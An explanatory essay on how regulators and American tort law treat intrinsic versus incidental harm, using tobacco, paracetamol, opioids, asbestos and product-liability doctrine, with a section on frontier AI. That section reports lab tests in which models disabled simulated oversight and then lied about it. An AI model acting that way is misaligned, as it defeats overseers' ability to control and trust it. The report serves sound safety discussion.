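# Intrinsic and Incidental Harm: How Regulators Classify Dangerous Industries, and Where Frontier AI Fits

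## What intrinsic and incidental harm mean

Governments allow the sale of many products that kill people, yet they treat the industries behind those products very differently. One possible explanation is whether the harm comes from ordinary use, as with cigarettes, or from something going wrong, as with paracetamol.

A cigarette harms the smoker even when it has no manufacturing defect and is smoked as the maker expects. According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Regulating nicotine and tobacco products*, tobacco products are the only legal products that kill up to half of their regular users when consumed as manufacturers recommend. WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco, including over 1.6 million among non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, which is unsafe at any level of exposure.

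Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is one of the most common painkillers, and experts consider it very safe for people who follow the label, according to Poison Control, an American advice service. Paracetamol poisoning is also the leading cause of acute liver failure in North America, Europe and Australia. *Role of Mitochondrial Iron Uptake in Acetaminophen Hepatotoxicity* describes the chemistry that makes the dose matter. At a normal dose, the body binds 85 to 90 per cent of the drug to harmless carrier molecules and excretes it. Enzymes turn a small part of the rest into a toxic compound, which is neutralised by glutathione, a substance the body makes. An overdose saturates this binding process, so the enzymes make more of the toxin, the glutathione runs out, and liver cells die. Roughly 500 people a year die this way in the United States and 150 to 200 in England and Wales,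 according to *Supportive Management of Severe Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen Overdose Twenty-Four Hours After Ingestion*. Some people overdose on purpose, while others do not notice that their cold remedy and their painkiller contain the same drug.

**Intrinsic harm** is harm that a properly made product causes when people use it carefully and as intended, such as a smoker's lung cancer. **Incidental harm** comes from a defect, an accident or misuse, such as a paracetamol patient's liver failure. **Misuse** means use outside the purpose or limits that the maker set, whether through ignorance or malice.

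These labels apply strictly to harms and only loosely to products. A cigarette that sets fire to a mattress does incidental harm, and paracetamol does intrinsic harm when it causes rare side effects at the right dose. Calling tobacco an intrinsically harmful industry is shorthand for saying that most of its harm is intrinsic. The labels also don't indicate how large a harm is, and incidental harm can be enormous. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), a release from the US public health agency, gives a provisional estimate of 44,564 American overdose deaths involving opioids in 2025, down from 55,296 the year before. The count includes deaths involving illegally made fentanyl as well as prescribed tablets. Nearly all the deaths it counts are incidental harm by the definition above.

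### Neighbouring terms in law and policy

Analysts use the distinction between intrinsic and incidental harm, but it is not a statutory category. Courts and regulators use related terms that partly overlap with it but sometimes divide harms differently.

The nearest equivalent comes from business ethics. Shift, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, keeps a list of warning signs in business models. Its *Red Flag # 10* is offering "products that harm when used as intended". Its examples are tobacco, cluster munitions and landmines, and autonomous weapons that pick targets without meaningful human oversight.

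American courts call some intrinsically harmful products "unavoidably unsafe". The phrase comes from comment k of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil injuries. *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm to User* (Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, 2002) reproduces the comment in full. Comment k covers products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its leading example is the old Pasteur rabies vaccine, which quite often injured the people who received it. Because rabies itself leads to a dreadful death, comment k treats selling the vaccine as fully justified. A seller who prepares it properly and gives proper warnings does not owe compensation merely because it hurt someone.

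The mismatch is reversed for "abnormally dangerous" activities. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's summary for students, the Restatement (Third) applies this label to an activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that is not in common usage. Blasting with explosives is the standard case. A blast that damages a neighbour's house is an accident, so the harm is incidental, but the law is harsher on the blaster than on most people who cause accidents. Courts also use the vaguer term "inherently dangerous", typically for things such as explosives and poisons that threaten injury even in sound condition.

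**Dual-use** describes material, knowledge or capabilities that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. The term is common in export control and biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) applies it to science that can advance healthcare or energy and can also help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Dual-use harm is mostly incidental, because it requires a person to put the thing to harmful use. It differs from the paracetamol case, where the person who misuses the painkiller is usually the victim, because someone who misuses a pathogen chooses to harm others.

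The table below sorts eight products and activities by the main source of their harm.

| Product or activity | Main source of harm | Who is hurt | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Intrinsic: smoke from ordinary use | Users, and bystanders | Pleasure, relief of craving |
| Petrol | Intrinsic: exhaust and carbon dioxide from ordinary use; also fires and spills | Mostly third parties | Transport |
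| Opioids | Mostly incidental: overdose and misuse; addiction can also follow prescribed use | Mostly users | Relief of severe pain |
| Vaccines | Intrinsic but usually rare: side effects of a sound dose | Users | Protection from disease, for users and others |
| Encryption | Incidental: criminals and hostile states hide behind it | Third parties | Privacy and secure commerce |
| Pathogen research | Incidental: laboratory accidents and deliberate release | Laboratory staff and third parties | Vaccines, treatments, early warning |
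| Dynamite | Incidental: blasts that go wrong despite care, and attacks | Workers and third parties | Mining and construction |
| Handguns | Contested: the gun works as designed when it wounds, but owners have many purposes | Users and third parties | Self-defence, policing, sport |

Some of these entries are disputable, especially the handgun one, and the tests for telling the two kinds of harm apart need their own discussion. The column on victims matters because who is harmed affects the case for regulation. In *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services* (2021), the law and economics scholars Faure, Visscher and Weber place products on a spectrum from "harm to oneself" to "harm to others". The state has less reason to overrule users who bear most of the harm themselves, because they can weigh it against what they gain. When the harm falls on strangers,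 buyers and sellers have little reason to take it into account. Petrol and cigarettes both do intrinsic harm but are far apart on this spectrum.

### Liability, licensing and self-regulation

A society can respond to a dangerous product before or after it hurts someone. The main response afterward is liability, in which the victim sues and a court decides whether the person or company responsible must pay.

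Most such claims rest on **negligence**, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. RVCC's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a college textbook, defines reasonable care as what a reasonably prudent person would have done in similar circumstances. **Strict liability** is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. If a quarry's explosion cracks the wall of a nearby house, a householder claiming negligence has to show that the quarry did something a careful operator would not have done. Under strict liability, the householder only has to show that the blast cracked the wall. The Illinois Courts' model jury instruction for such cases makes the blaster liable "regardless of the amount of care used", with a possible exception for people who knew the danger and voluntarily exposed themselves to it.

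The two rules also differ in who decides how much safety is enough. Under negligence, a judge or jury decides. Faure and colleagues point out that under strict liability the producer decides, because it will pay for the harm either way and has to work out which precautions are worth their cost.

**Licensing** applies before any harm occurs, by forbidding an activity or sale until an authority approves it. For example, a new medicine must pass review before a pharmacy can stock it. Licensing is the strictest form of what economists call safety regulation, which also includes standards that firms must meet without needing prior approval.

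Faure and colleagues use four criteria, proposed by the economist Steven Shavell in 1984, to choose between liability and advance regulation. The first is whether the government or the firm knows more about the risk. The second is whether the firm could pay for the worst damage it might do. A company with ten million in assets would lose no more from causing a billion in damage than from causing ten million. The third is whether victims would sue. People who each lose a little seldom bother, and people who fall ill decades later struggle to prove the cause, so a passive smoker, for example, is unlikely to sue. The fourth is administrative cost, which is lower under liability because courts act only when someone brings a case.

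For legal but unhealthy products, the three scholars find that every criterion except cost favours rules set in advance, and favours them more strongly when the victims are third parties. But they warn that an organised industry can lobby for weak rules or weak enforcement, and they cite tobacco and cars as examples. Where that has happened, the threat of lawsuits is worth keeping alongside the regulator.

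**Self-regulation** means that an industry writes and enforces its own safety rules. A firm usually understands its product better than any official does, but it also profits from lenient rules. A contributor to City Journal, an American policy magazine, calls self-regulation "an old and often successful means" of handling new technologies and recommends it for AI. Much of AI safety already works this way. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues say such risk management is still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law.

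### What people expect to follow from the distinction

People commonly expect regulators to respond to intrinsic harm with restriction and distrust, and to incidental harm with safeguards and cooperation, because the seller's incentives differ. If ordinary use of a product causes the harm, every extra sale adds to it, and the company can't reduce it much without shrinking its business. If the harm comes from failures, the company has its own reasons to prevent them, since a contaminated batch brings lawsuits and drives customers away. A regulator can then treat the company as a partner with useful knowledge.

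Tobacco policy fits this picture. A British law that received royal assent on 29 April 2026 makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, so the legal market will shrink as the population ages. Smoking causes around 80,000 deaths a year in the UK, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). WHO is also explicit about its distrust of the industry, and sees a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health. Paracetamol, by contrast, gets dose limits and warning labels, and nobody proposes to phase it out.

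But two well-chosen examples do not establish a rule, and some cases in the table do not fit it. The rabies vaccine did intrinsic harm yet received legal protection. Petrol does intrinsic harm whenever an engine runs, yet governments have mostly let people keep buying it. The argument from incentives is also incomplete, because a drug company earns as much from a tablet that someone misuses as from one that relieves pain, and harm to strangers costs a seller little unless the law makes the seller pay. The expectation therefore needs testing against each industry's record, and the size of the benefit or the identity of the victims may explain more than the source of the harm does.

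### Frontier AI

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it somewhat more broadly, including specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on either kind of model, and sets no threshold of size or computing power. By late 2026 these systems write software, operate other programs and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, and they match or beat people on some tests. Research laboratories, factories and public services use them. Few organisations can build one, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known builders are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Discussions of the dangers distinguish misuse from loss of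 control. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as writing scam messages or malicious code. **Loss of control** means an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop, and it can happen even when no user intends harm.

The evidence for these two dangers is uneven. The World Internet Conference finds that AI has already done real damage in areas including misuse and crime, but considers the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this. They also reported laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal at all costs, disabled simulated oversight and then gave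 false accounts of what they had done. Judgements about what AI systems can do date quickly, because the length of task that agents could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Misuse of AI is incidental harm by definition, which puts a chatbot in the same category as encryption or a pathogen laboratory. Loss of control is harder to classify. If it results from a fault in training that better engineering would remove, it is a defect, and the comparison with medicines holds. If it comes with building any sufficiently capable agent, even when the builder is careful and the user means no harm, it is intrinsic, and the comparison with tobacco seems less strange.

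## How to tell the two apart, and where the tests fail

Harms from many older products are as hard to classify as loss of control. Four tests can help decide whether a harm is intrinsic or incidental, but each works poorly for some products, and their results often conflict.

### Four tests

The **perfect-use test** follows from the definition of intrinsic harm. It measures the harm that would remain if the factory made every unit without a flaw and every customer used it carefully and as intended. The test works well for ham. The harm from ham that carries listeria is incidental because a cleaner factory would prevent it, while the bowel cancer some people get from eating ham every day is intrinsic because it would occur even if the factory were spotless.

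The test works badly for handguns because people disagree about what they are for. If they are for target shooting, every shooting of a person is misuse, but if they are for self-defence, wounding a burglar is an intended use. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, distinguishes the function a designer intended from the functions users intend, and gives dynamite as a case where they differ. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend it for killing people, but others have used it that way. Relying on the maker's stated purpose also invites abuse, since a company that writes narrow enough instructions can describe almost any injury as misuse.

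**Separability** is the degree to which someone can remove the harmful part of a product without losing what makes it useful. The less separable a harm is, the more it looks intrinsic. Most of the disease that smoking causes comes from the smoke rather than the nicotine, and a patch delivers nicotine without smoke, so a regulator can push smokers towards other sources of the drug. But the test gives a different answer if the product is defined as the cigarette rather than as nicotine, because a cigarette has to produce smoke.

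Handguns are also hard to classify. A gun must be able to wound someone to be useful for self-defence, but most owners never shoot anybody, so it would be odd to call a murder intrinsic harm. Designers can keep that ability and still make a gun harder for some people to use. *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'* describes a gun with a two-part trigger that requires adult-sized hands and mature coordination, which makes it harder for a child to kill with it. AI developers have a similar choice between removing a dangerous capability and limiting who can use it.

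The **consent test** sorts harms by whether they fall on willing users or on other people. It helps identify harms that are easy to miss when careless customers are blamed. A waiter who breathes smoke in a bar never bought the cigarettes, and no instruction on the packet could have protected him. But the test misclassifies the harm when criminals use encryption to hide. Their victims did not consent, so the test counts the harm as intrinsic, though it is clearly incidental. Consent is also hard to establish. Many smokers became dependent on nicotine as teenagers, and many workers handled asbestos before anyone told them it was dangerous.

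The **permanence test** separates harm that the laws of nature make unavoidable from harm that is unavoidable only with present knowledge. The old rabies vaccine caused the second kind. Its makers used nerve tissue from infected animals, and traces of that tissue could set off dangerous inflammation in the patient's brain. Later manufacturers removed the cause of the injury by growing the virus in cell cultures instead. The harm was intrinsic to the old vaccine, but vaccinating against rabies never required it.

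Nobody can apply this test with confidence while the science is unfinished. Opioids relieve pain and suppress breathing by acting on the same receptor. Chemists have been trying to make safer opioids for more than a century. When Bayer began selling heroin in 1898, some doctors believed it was less addictive than morphine. The repeated failures might reflect a biological limit, or chemists may not have found the right approach yet.

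### Five hard cases

The table below applies the tests to five products that people classify differently.

| Product | Harm under perfect use | Separability | Who bears the harm | Fixed by nature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine without smoke | Dependence, with far less disease than smoking | High for smoke, low for dependence | Mostly users | Probably, for dependence |
| Fossil fuels with carbon capture | Some carbon dioxide and other pollution | Partial at power stations, very low in cars | Mostly others | Making carbon dioxide is; releasing it is not |
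| Prescribed opioids | Side effects and some addiction | Low so far | Mostly patients | Unknown |
| Handguns | Depends on whose purpose counts | Low, except by limiting who can fire | Owners and others | Yes, if the purpose is to wound |
| Asbestos | High for people who cut it, low beside intact board | Very low, though substitutes exist | Mostly workers | Yes |

People disagree about whether nicotine pouches and patches are intrinsically harmful because they disagree about whether dependence is a serious harm in itself. Those who compare nicotine with caffeine think it isn't. A product's effect also depends on the customer, since a pouch is a large improvement for a smoker who switches but a new risk for a teenager who has never smoked.

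Carbon capture can change the kind of harm a power station does. Burning coal or gas always produces carbon dioxide, so without capture the harm is intrinsic. Capture equipment removes most of the carbon dioxide from the exhaust, and the operator stores it underground. Much of the remaining danger is incidental, because it comes from equipment failures or storage leaks. This classification holds only if the power station and its capture equipment count as a single product. The fuel is unchanged, and the company that supplies it may also sell petrol for cars, which cannot practically carry capture equipment. Capture at the power station also does not stop methane escaping from gas wells.

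For prescribed opioids, the perfect-use test and the death statistics give different results. Most overdose deaths are incidental harm, but some patients become addicted while following their prescriptions. How openly companies described that danger became a central issue in later lawsuits. Addiction also makes the test's assumption of careful use less realistic, because the drug itself can make a patient less able to keep to the dose.

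More than half of American gun deaths are suicides. The consent test counts these deaths as harm to users, where the case for interfering is usually weaker. That seems wrong for people in a short-lived crisis, many of whom would not have made the same choice a week later.

Asbestos is useful because its fibres are fine, strong and resistant to heat and decay. Their fineness and durability also let them lodge in the lungs and stay there for decades. The harm from asbestos board is intrinsic if its intended use includes sawing, renovation and demolition. These stages should count, because the maker knows that builders have to saw the board to fit it and that every building is eventually renovated or demolished. If they are excluded, makers could argue that the board is safe in normal use, since intact board releases few fibres.

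When the tests conflict, the label should follow the perfect-use test, because that test applies the definition itself. Separability still shows what changes a regulator could reasonably demand, and the victims' consent affects how strong the case for them is. The permanence test is a reminder that the label may need revising when the science improves.

None of the four tests depends on how much good a product does. Chemotherapy often makes patients seriously ill at the right dose, and that harm is intrinsic even when the treatment saves their lives. A large benefit can justify accepting a harm, but it does not make the harm incidental. Some harms may be impossible to justify this way. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, points out that slavery created economic growth, but that people judge it evil without weighing the growth against the suffering.

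### The share of harm and the amount of harm

The perfect-use test can also produce a number, the share of a product's total harm that would remain if everyone made it perfectly and used it carefully. The figures below are invented to show how that share varies.

| Product (invented figures) | Users | Deaths a year | Deaths remaining under perfect use | Intrinsic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal cigarette | 20,000 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
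| Painkiller | 30 million | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Motor fuel | 40 million | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |

The herbal cigarette has the highest intrinsic share and by far the fewest deaths. Banning it would save at most 50 lives a year, while halving the painkiller's 1,900 incidental deaths would save 950. The painkiller also causes more intrinsic deaths than the herbal cigarette, 100 against 45, because far more people take it.

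The intrinsic share can also rise when a product becomes safer. Suppose new packaging prevented every overdose. The painkiller's deaths would fall from 2,000 to 100, but all 100 would be intrinsic, so its intrinsic share would rise from 5 to 100 per cent. A regulator who ranked products by intrinsic share would then move the painkiller to the top of the list, even though it had become much safer.

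A person deciding whether to use one of these products needs another figure, the yearly risk of death per user. The herbal cigarette kills 1 in 400 of its users each year and the painkiller 1 in 15,000, so the cigarette is a much worse choice for an individual even though it barely affects national statistics. Real figures would be less certain, because researchers never observe perfect use and would have to estimate it.

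### Hazard and risk

Chemical regulators distinguish a substance's **hazard**, its capacity to cause harm, from its **risk**, which also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is under actual exposure. Acid in a sealed drum is as hazardous as acid in an open one, but it poses much less risk.

Governments can base rules on hazard or on risk. Under the European Union's pesticide law, officials generally refuse to approve an ingredient they have classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen, with narrow exceptions such as negligible exposure. This rule is based mainly on hazard. Under the main American law on industrial chemicals, officials must decide whether a substance presents an unreasonable risk under the conditions in which people use it.

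The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, publishes the best-known list of cancer hazards. IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent that can cause cancer, and a cancer risk as the estimated probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. The agency groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they are hazards. Group 1, for agents with convincing evidence that they cause cancer in humans, includes tobacco smoking, asbestos and, since 2015, processed meat such as ham, sausages and bacon. Red meat is one step lower, in Group 2A, because the studies linking it to bowel cancer could not rule out other explanations.

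Processed meat accounts for far fewer cancer deaths than tobacco, although many people took the 2015 decision to mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes. IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat* rejects that reading. It cites Global Burden of Disease Project estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, against about 1 million from tobacco smoking. Data from ten studies suggested that each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18 per cent. If 4 in 100 people would otherwise get the disease, a daily portion would raise that to slightly under 5 in 100.

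A small risk can still matter when many people are exposed to it, as with the invented painkiller. In IARC (2015), Kurt Straif, then head of the classification programme, compared the risk from processed meat to the lung cancer risk from passive smoking, and said the meat risk mattered for public health because so many people eat meat.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, objects that an IARC classification sets off policy and commercial decisions around the world even when the risk is tiny. Its members have an interest in fewer restrictions, but the concern that people misread the classifications is fair. The Centre for Food Safety (2025), a food regulator in Hong Kong, also says it is misleading to compare the risks of different agents just because they are in the same IARC group.

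IARC argues that a hazard can be worth identifying even where the risk looks low, because low exposure may be widespread and many populations have no record of their exposure. The agency leaves regulation to governments, and in 2019 it replaced the word "risks" with "hazards" in the title of its series. But it also says that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health". That action can take years. According to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026), the organisation was still developing a guideline on how much red and processed meat to eat eleven years after the classification.

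Hazard is broader than intrinsic harm. Asbestos inside an intact wall is still a hazard, although it does almost no harm there. Harm is intrinsic only if careful, intended use exposes someone. A poison that workers handle only in sealed equipment can therefore be extremely hazardous even though most of its harm is incidental.

### Whether technologies are neutral

A more general objection to the idea of intrinsic harm is what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave it a full defence in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill".

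In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if an object contained values in any meaningful sense, people could find them by examining it, but they cannot. A blueprint of a bridge shows heights and distances, and an inspector of the finished bridge sees only stone and pavement. Pitt argues that values are what motivate people to act, so they belong to the people who design and use the bridge.

Pitt chose a bridge because of Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the best-known statement of the opposite view. Winner argued that Robert Moses, who planned much of twentieth-century New York, deliberately built some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island so that buses could not use the roads beneath them. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then have trouble reaching the beaches. On this account, the bridges kept having this discriminatory effect without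 anyone making further decisions. Winner also argued that some technologies require particular political arrangements whatever their designers want, and gave nuclear power as an example. Democracies such as France have run nuclear plants for decades, which counts against the strictest form of that claim.

The bridge story is historically doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces it to two interviews in a 1974 biography of Moses. One was with a planner who was recalling the bridges almost half a century after they were built. American parkways, with apparently one exception, excluded buses and lorries anyway, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Visitors could also reach the beaches by ordinary roads.

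This damages Winner's example more than his thesis. As Heyndels points out, Pitt claims that objects *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample would refute him. Miller offers as a counterexample city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Under Miller's rule, an object embodies a value if its function reflects that value, the function depends on certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

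Pitt's best reply is that calling the bench hostile is just another way of saying that the city council wanted homeless people to sleep elsewhere. All human decisions involve values, so in that trivial sense every object does too. Miller answers that objects outlast the decisions behind them. A later council may regret the policy and still have the benches, and a city that built its underground railway without lifts cannot easily make it accessible to disabled people a century later.

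Heyndels thinks Miller's arguments leave Pitt a way out, because a defender of neutrality can always say that the metal in the bench is the same whatever people want from it. Heyndels's own, stronger reply is that a list of physical properties does not fully describe a bench or a bridge, because part of being an artefact is having a function. Researchers discover functions by ordinary means, as biologists do for the heart and historians do for old buildings. If a function is observable and is good or bad, then the value that goes with it is observable too. Heyndels still holds the human creators responsible, so the two sides are closer than the slogan about guns suggests.

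The dispute has little bearing on cigarettes. Tobacco smoke damages the lungs whatever anyone intends, so a cigarette does intrinsic harm even if Pitt is right about values. Whether technology is neutral matters more when the harm depends on a human choice, as with guns, because it affects who deserves the blame. An essay from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, notes that the neutrality thesis appeals to inventors because it seems to absolve them and to favour open innovation. But a regulator can act without settling who is to blame, as long as it knows whether a design makes deaths more likely. The child-resistant trigger shows that design can change that likelihood without any change in human nature. The slogan is weakest for autonomous weapons, which can select and kill a person without anyone deciding on that particular death.

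## Defective products and abnormally dangerous activities

Regulators can sometimes leave the question of blame open, but a court hearing an injury claim has to decide whether the victim or someone else will bear the cost. American courts seem inconsistent in how they treat dangers that no amount of care can remove. Product sellers have often been able to defend themselves by showing that the danger was unavoidable, yet unavoidable danger is the main reason for imposing strict liability on people who carry on activities such as blasting.

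Both rules come from the Restatements of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, writes these summaries of court-made law, which are not binding until a state adopts them. States quickly adopted the Second Restatement's rule on products, section 402A. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, counts thirty-seven states and the District of Columbia that had done so by the late 1980s.

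### Good tobacco and contaminated butter

Section 402A applies to a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". A business that sells such a product must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care and the victim bought it from someone else. The victim must prove that the product was defective when it left the seller.

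Comment i, one of the official notes reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, defines "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what people in the community generally know about the product. Lawyers call this the consumer expectations test. In the comment's examples, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a by-product of fermentation, is. Good butter is not unreasonably dangerous even if it leads to heart attacks, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil is. "Good tobacco" is not unreasonably dangerous although smoking may be harmful, but tobacco containing something like marijuana may be.

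These pairs match the distinction between intrinsic and incidental harm almost exactly. The seller is liable for contamination but not for harm from the pure product, so tobacco, the clearest case of intrinsic harm, was protected by name. The rationale is that buyers who know about a danger get what they expected. That rationale is weak for someone who became addicted at twelve, and it does not cover a bystander who breathes the smoke. It also means a seller becomes safer from lawsuits as the danger of its product becomes better known.

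Comment k protects sellers for a different reason, the product's benefit. The text on the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site covers the old rabies vaccine, as well as new or experimental drugs that doctors have not had time to test fully, if experience so far justifies selling them. Sellers are still liable if a batch is contaminated or a warning is missing. Courts disagree about whether comment k covers every prescription drug or only those that a court finds worth their risks. Most American claims over vaccine injuries now go to a separate compensation programme.

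Cigarette makers therefore got their protection more easily than makers of the rabies vaccine, who had to show that their product was useful enough to justify the danger. Cigarette makers could rely on the public's knowledge of the danger and did not have to show any benefit.

### Proving that a safer design existed

Section 402A was written mainly with contaminated food and badly made goods in mind. These have **manufacturing defects**, which are easy to identify because the faulty unit differs from the others on the production line. A **design defect** is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it and comparing units won't expose it.

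The consumer expectations test often fails here. A table saw's blade is in plain view, so a saw without a guard is as dangerous as its buyer expects, even if a guard would have been cheap. Buyers of a complicated machine may have no particular expectations about its safety. Courts increasingly turned to a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older test, although its supporters consider it more favorable to injured people.

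Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, which the Institute adopted in 1997, has a separate rule for designs. A design is defective if a **reasonable alternative design** would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and the product is "not reasonably safe" without it. A court can consider the likelihood and size of the harm, the warnings, what buyers expect, and how the alternative would affect the product's cost, durability and appearance.

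Suppose a guard adds $40 to the cost of a saw and prevents a $60,000 injury on one saw in every 500. The guard prevents an average of $120 in injury costs per saw. If the guard does not make the saw much harder to use, selling the saw without it is unreasonable.

Courts make the same comparison in negligence cases. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted section 2(b), acknowledge this in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), explaining that they put Judge Learned Hand's negligence formula into plain words. Under that formula, a person is careless for skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The drafters kept the word "negligence" out of the main rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability and might have rejected the whole project.

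They also distinguish two ways of weighing risk against utility. Marginal analysis compares the saw with the same saw plus a guard. Aggregate analysis compares all the harm table saws do with all the good they do, whether or not anyone could make them safer. Section 2(b) calls for marginal analysis, so liability requires that the danger be separable from the product. If nobody can remove the danger without spoiling the product, the victim has no alternative design to offer and normally loses, which means sellers are least likely to pay for the most intrinsic harms.

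### Liability for a whole kind of product

**Product category liability** would close this gap by making a company liable for selling a kind of product at all, even if no safer version exists. The usual candidates are cigarettes, cheap handguns and above-ground swimming pools. The Third Restatement addresses the idea in two comments to section 2.

Under comment d, victims generally must show an alternative design even when they claim that the product should never have been sold. The comment lists alcohol, firearms and above-ground pools among the common products that the ordinary rules cover. Its stated reason is that courts have generally thought legislatures and agencies better placed to decide whether people should be able to buy widely used but dangerous products.

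Under an exception in comment e, a court might hold a seller liable even without an alternative design if the product is "manifestly unreasonable", with very little social value and a high degree of danger. The official illustration is a novelty cigar that explodes and burns the smoker's face. According to Toke, a lawyer who represented injured people proposed the exception, and the Institute accepted it in 1994. The drafters later wrote that comment e merely allows for the possibility that an unusual case might arise, and does not recommend category liability.

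Ellen Wertheimer, a law professor, argued for category liability in *The Smoke Gets in Their Eyes* (1994). According to Toke, she sees it as an extension of existing law, since courts already weigh risk against utility for a single design and could do the same for a whole category. Other supporters add that some buyers cannot judge extreme risks rationally, and that companies can spread the cost of injuries across all their customers by raising prices.

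Higher prices would also reduce the harm. Suppose a packet of cigarettes sells for $8 and causes an average of $20 of illness, again with invented figures. If the makers had to pay for the illness and passed on the whole cost, a packet would sell for $28. People willing to pay that much could still smoke, but many people would smoke less or never start.

Toke opposes even the narrow exception in comment e. He expects lawyers to use it against trampolines, three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles and other popular products, until little of the rule is left. He also thinks courts are poorly suited to judge whole categories of product. A jury hears from one injured person and one manufacturer, but whether society should have swimming pools depends on the interests of millions of people who are not part of the case. Richard Ausness, another law professor, and the defence lawyers Victor Schwartz and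 Cary Silverman have also argued against category liability.

Twerski and Henderson object on practical grounds to a broader proposal that would make a company pay for every injury its product caused. Almost any accident has several products among its causes, so courts would struggle to decide which manufacturer should pay. Insurers would also have trouble, because customers who knew they would be compensated would have less reason to be careful. A rule limited to products whose total risks exceed their benefits would produce fewer claims, but careless use of those products would still be a problem.

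Courts have rarely accepted category liability. Toke counts three decisions that did, and legislatures overrode all of them. The cases usually cited concern cheap handguns in Maryland, an above-ground pool in New Jersey and asbestos in Louisiana. Twerski and Henderson argue that American courts have never imposed category liability. These accounts may differ because the courts in those cases ruled only that such a claim could succeed and did not themselves award damages.

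The overrides may show elected representatives correcting judges who had gone too far, or the power of organised industries, which Faure and colleagues warn can lobby for weak rules. The argument for leaving the matter to legislatures is stronger against a court-ordered ban than against damages, because a company that pays for injuries can go on selling. But large enough damages can destroy the market for a product, and a jury would then have achieved much the same result as a ban without a vote by the legislature.

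### Cigarettes designed to be more addictive

Smokers got around this obstacle by challenging the design of a particular brand. Barbara Izzarelli began smoking Salem menthol cigarettes in the early 1970s, when she was about twelve, and eventually smoked two or three packets a day. She developed cancer of the larynx at thirty-six, and her treatment included removing the larynx. Her lawsuit against the manufacturer, R.J. Reynolds, was separate from the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and state governments.

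According to her evidence, Reynolds had found in its own research that a smoker needs at least five to eight milligrams of nicotine a day to stay addicted. By the early 1970s it had lowered the nicotine that each Salem delivered from 3.1 milligrams to 1.3. By these figures, a smoker needed about four to six cigarettes a day to stay addicted, up from two or three. The company also added ammonia compounds, which turned the nicotine into a form that reaches the brain faster. Each additional cigarette contained 15 to 19 milligrams of tar, although Reynolds could make cigarettes with one milligram or less.

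The jury found for Izzarelli but assigned her 42 per cent of the responsibility, which reduced her compensation to about $8 million. Punitive damages and interest brought the total to $28 million. Reynolds appealed, arguing that comment i protected it because nothing had contaminated the tobacco. The federal appeals court asked the Connecticut Supreme Court whether state law supported this defence.

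Writing for the majority in *Barbara A. Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, Justice McDonald (2016) concluded that comment i did not bar Izzarelli's claim. He accepted that a cigarette that causes cancer does not fall below an ordinary buyer's minimum expectations, so Izzarelli would have lost under comment i's test. But Connecticut now uses that test only when a product fails so plainly that a jury needs no expert to explain the problem. In other design cases, the jury weighs risk against utility, and the buyer's knowledge is only one factor. McDonald thought that automatic protection for well-known dangers would remove an important reason to make products safer, and would also protect a company that had deliberately made a known danger worse.

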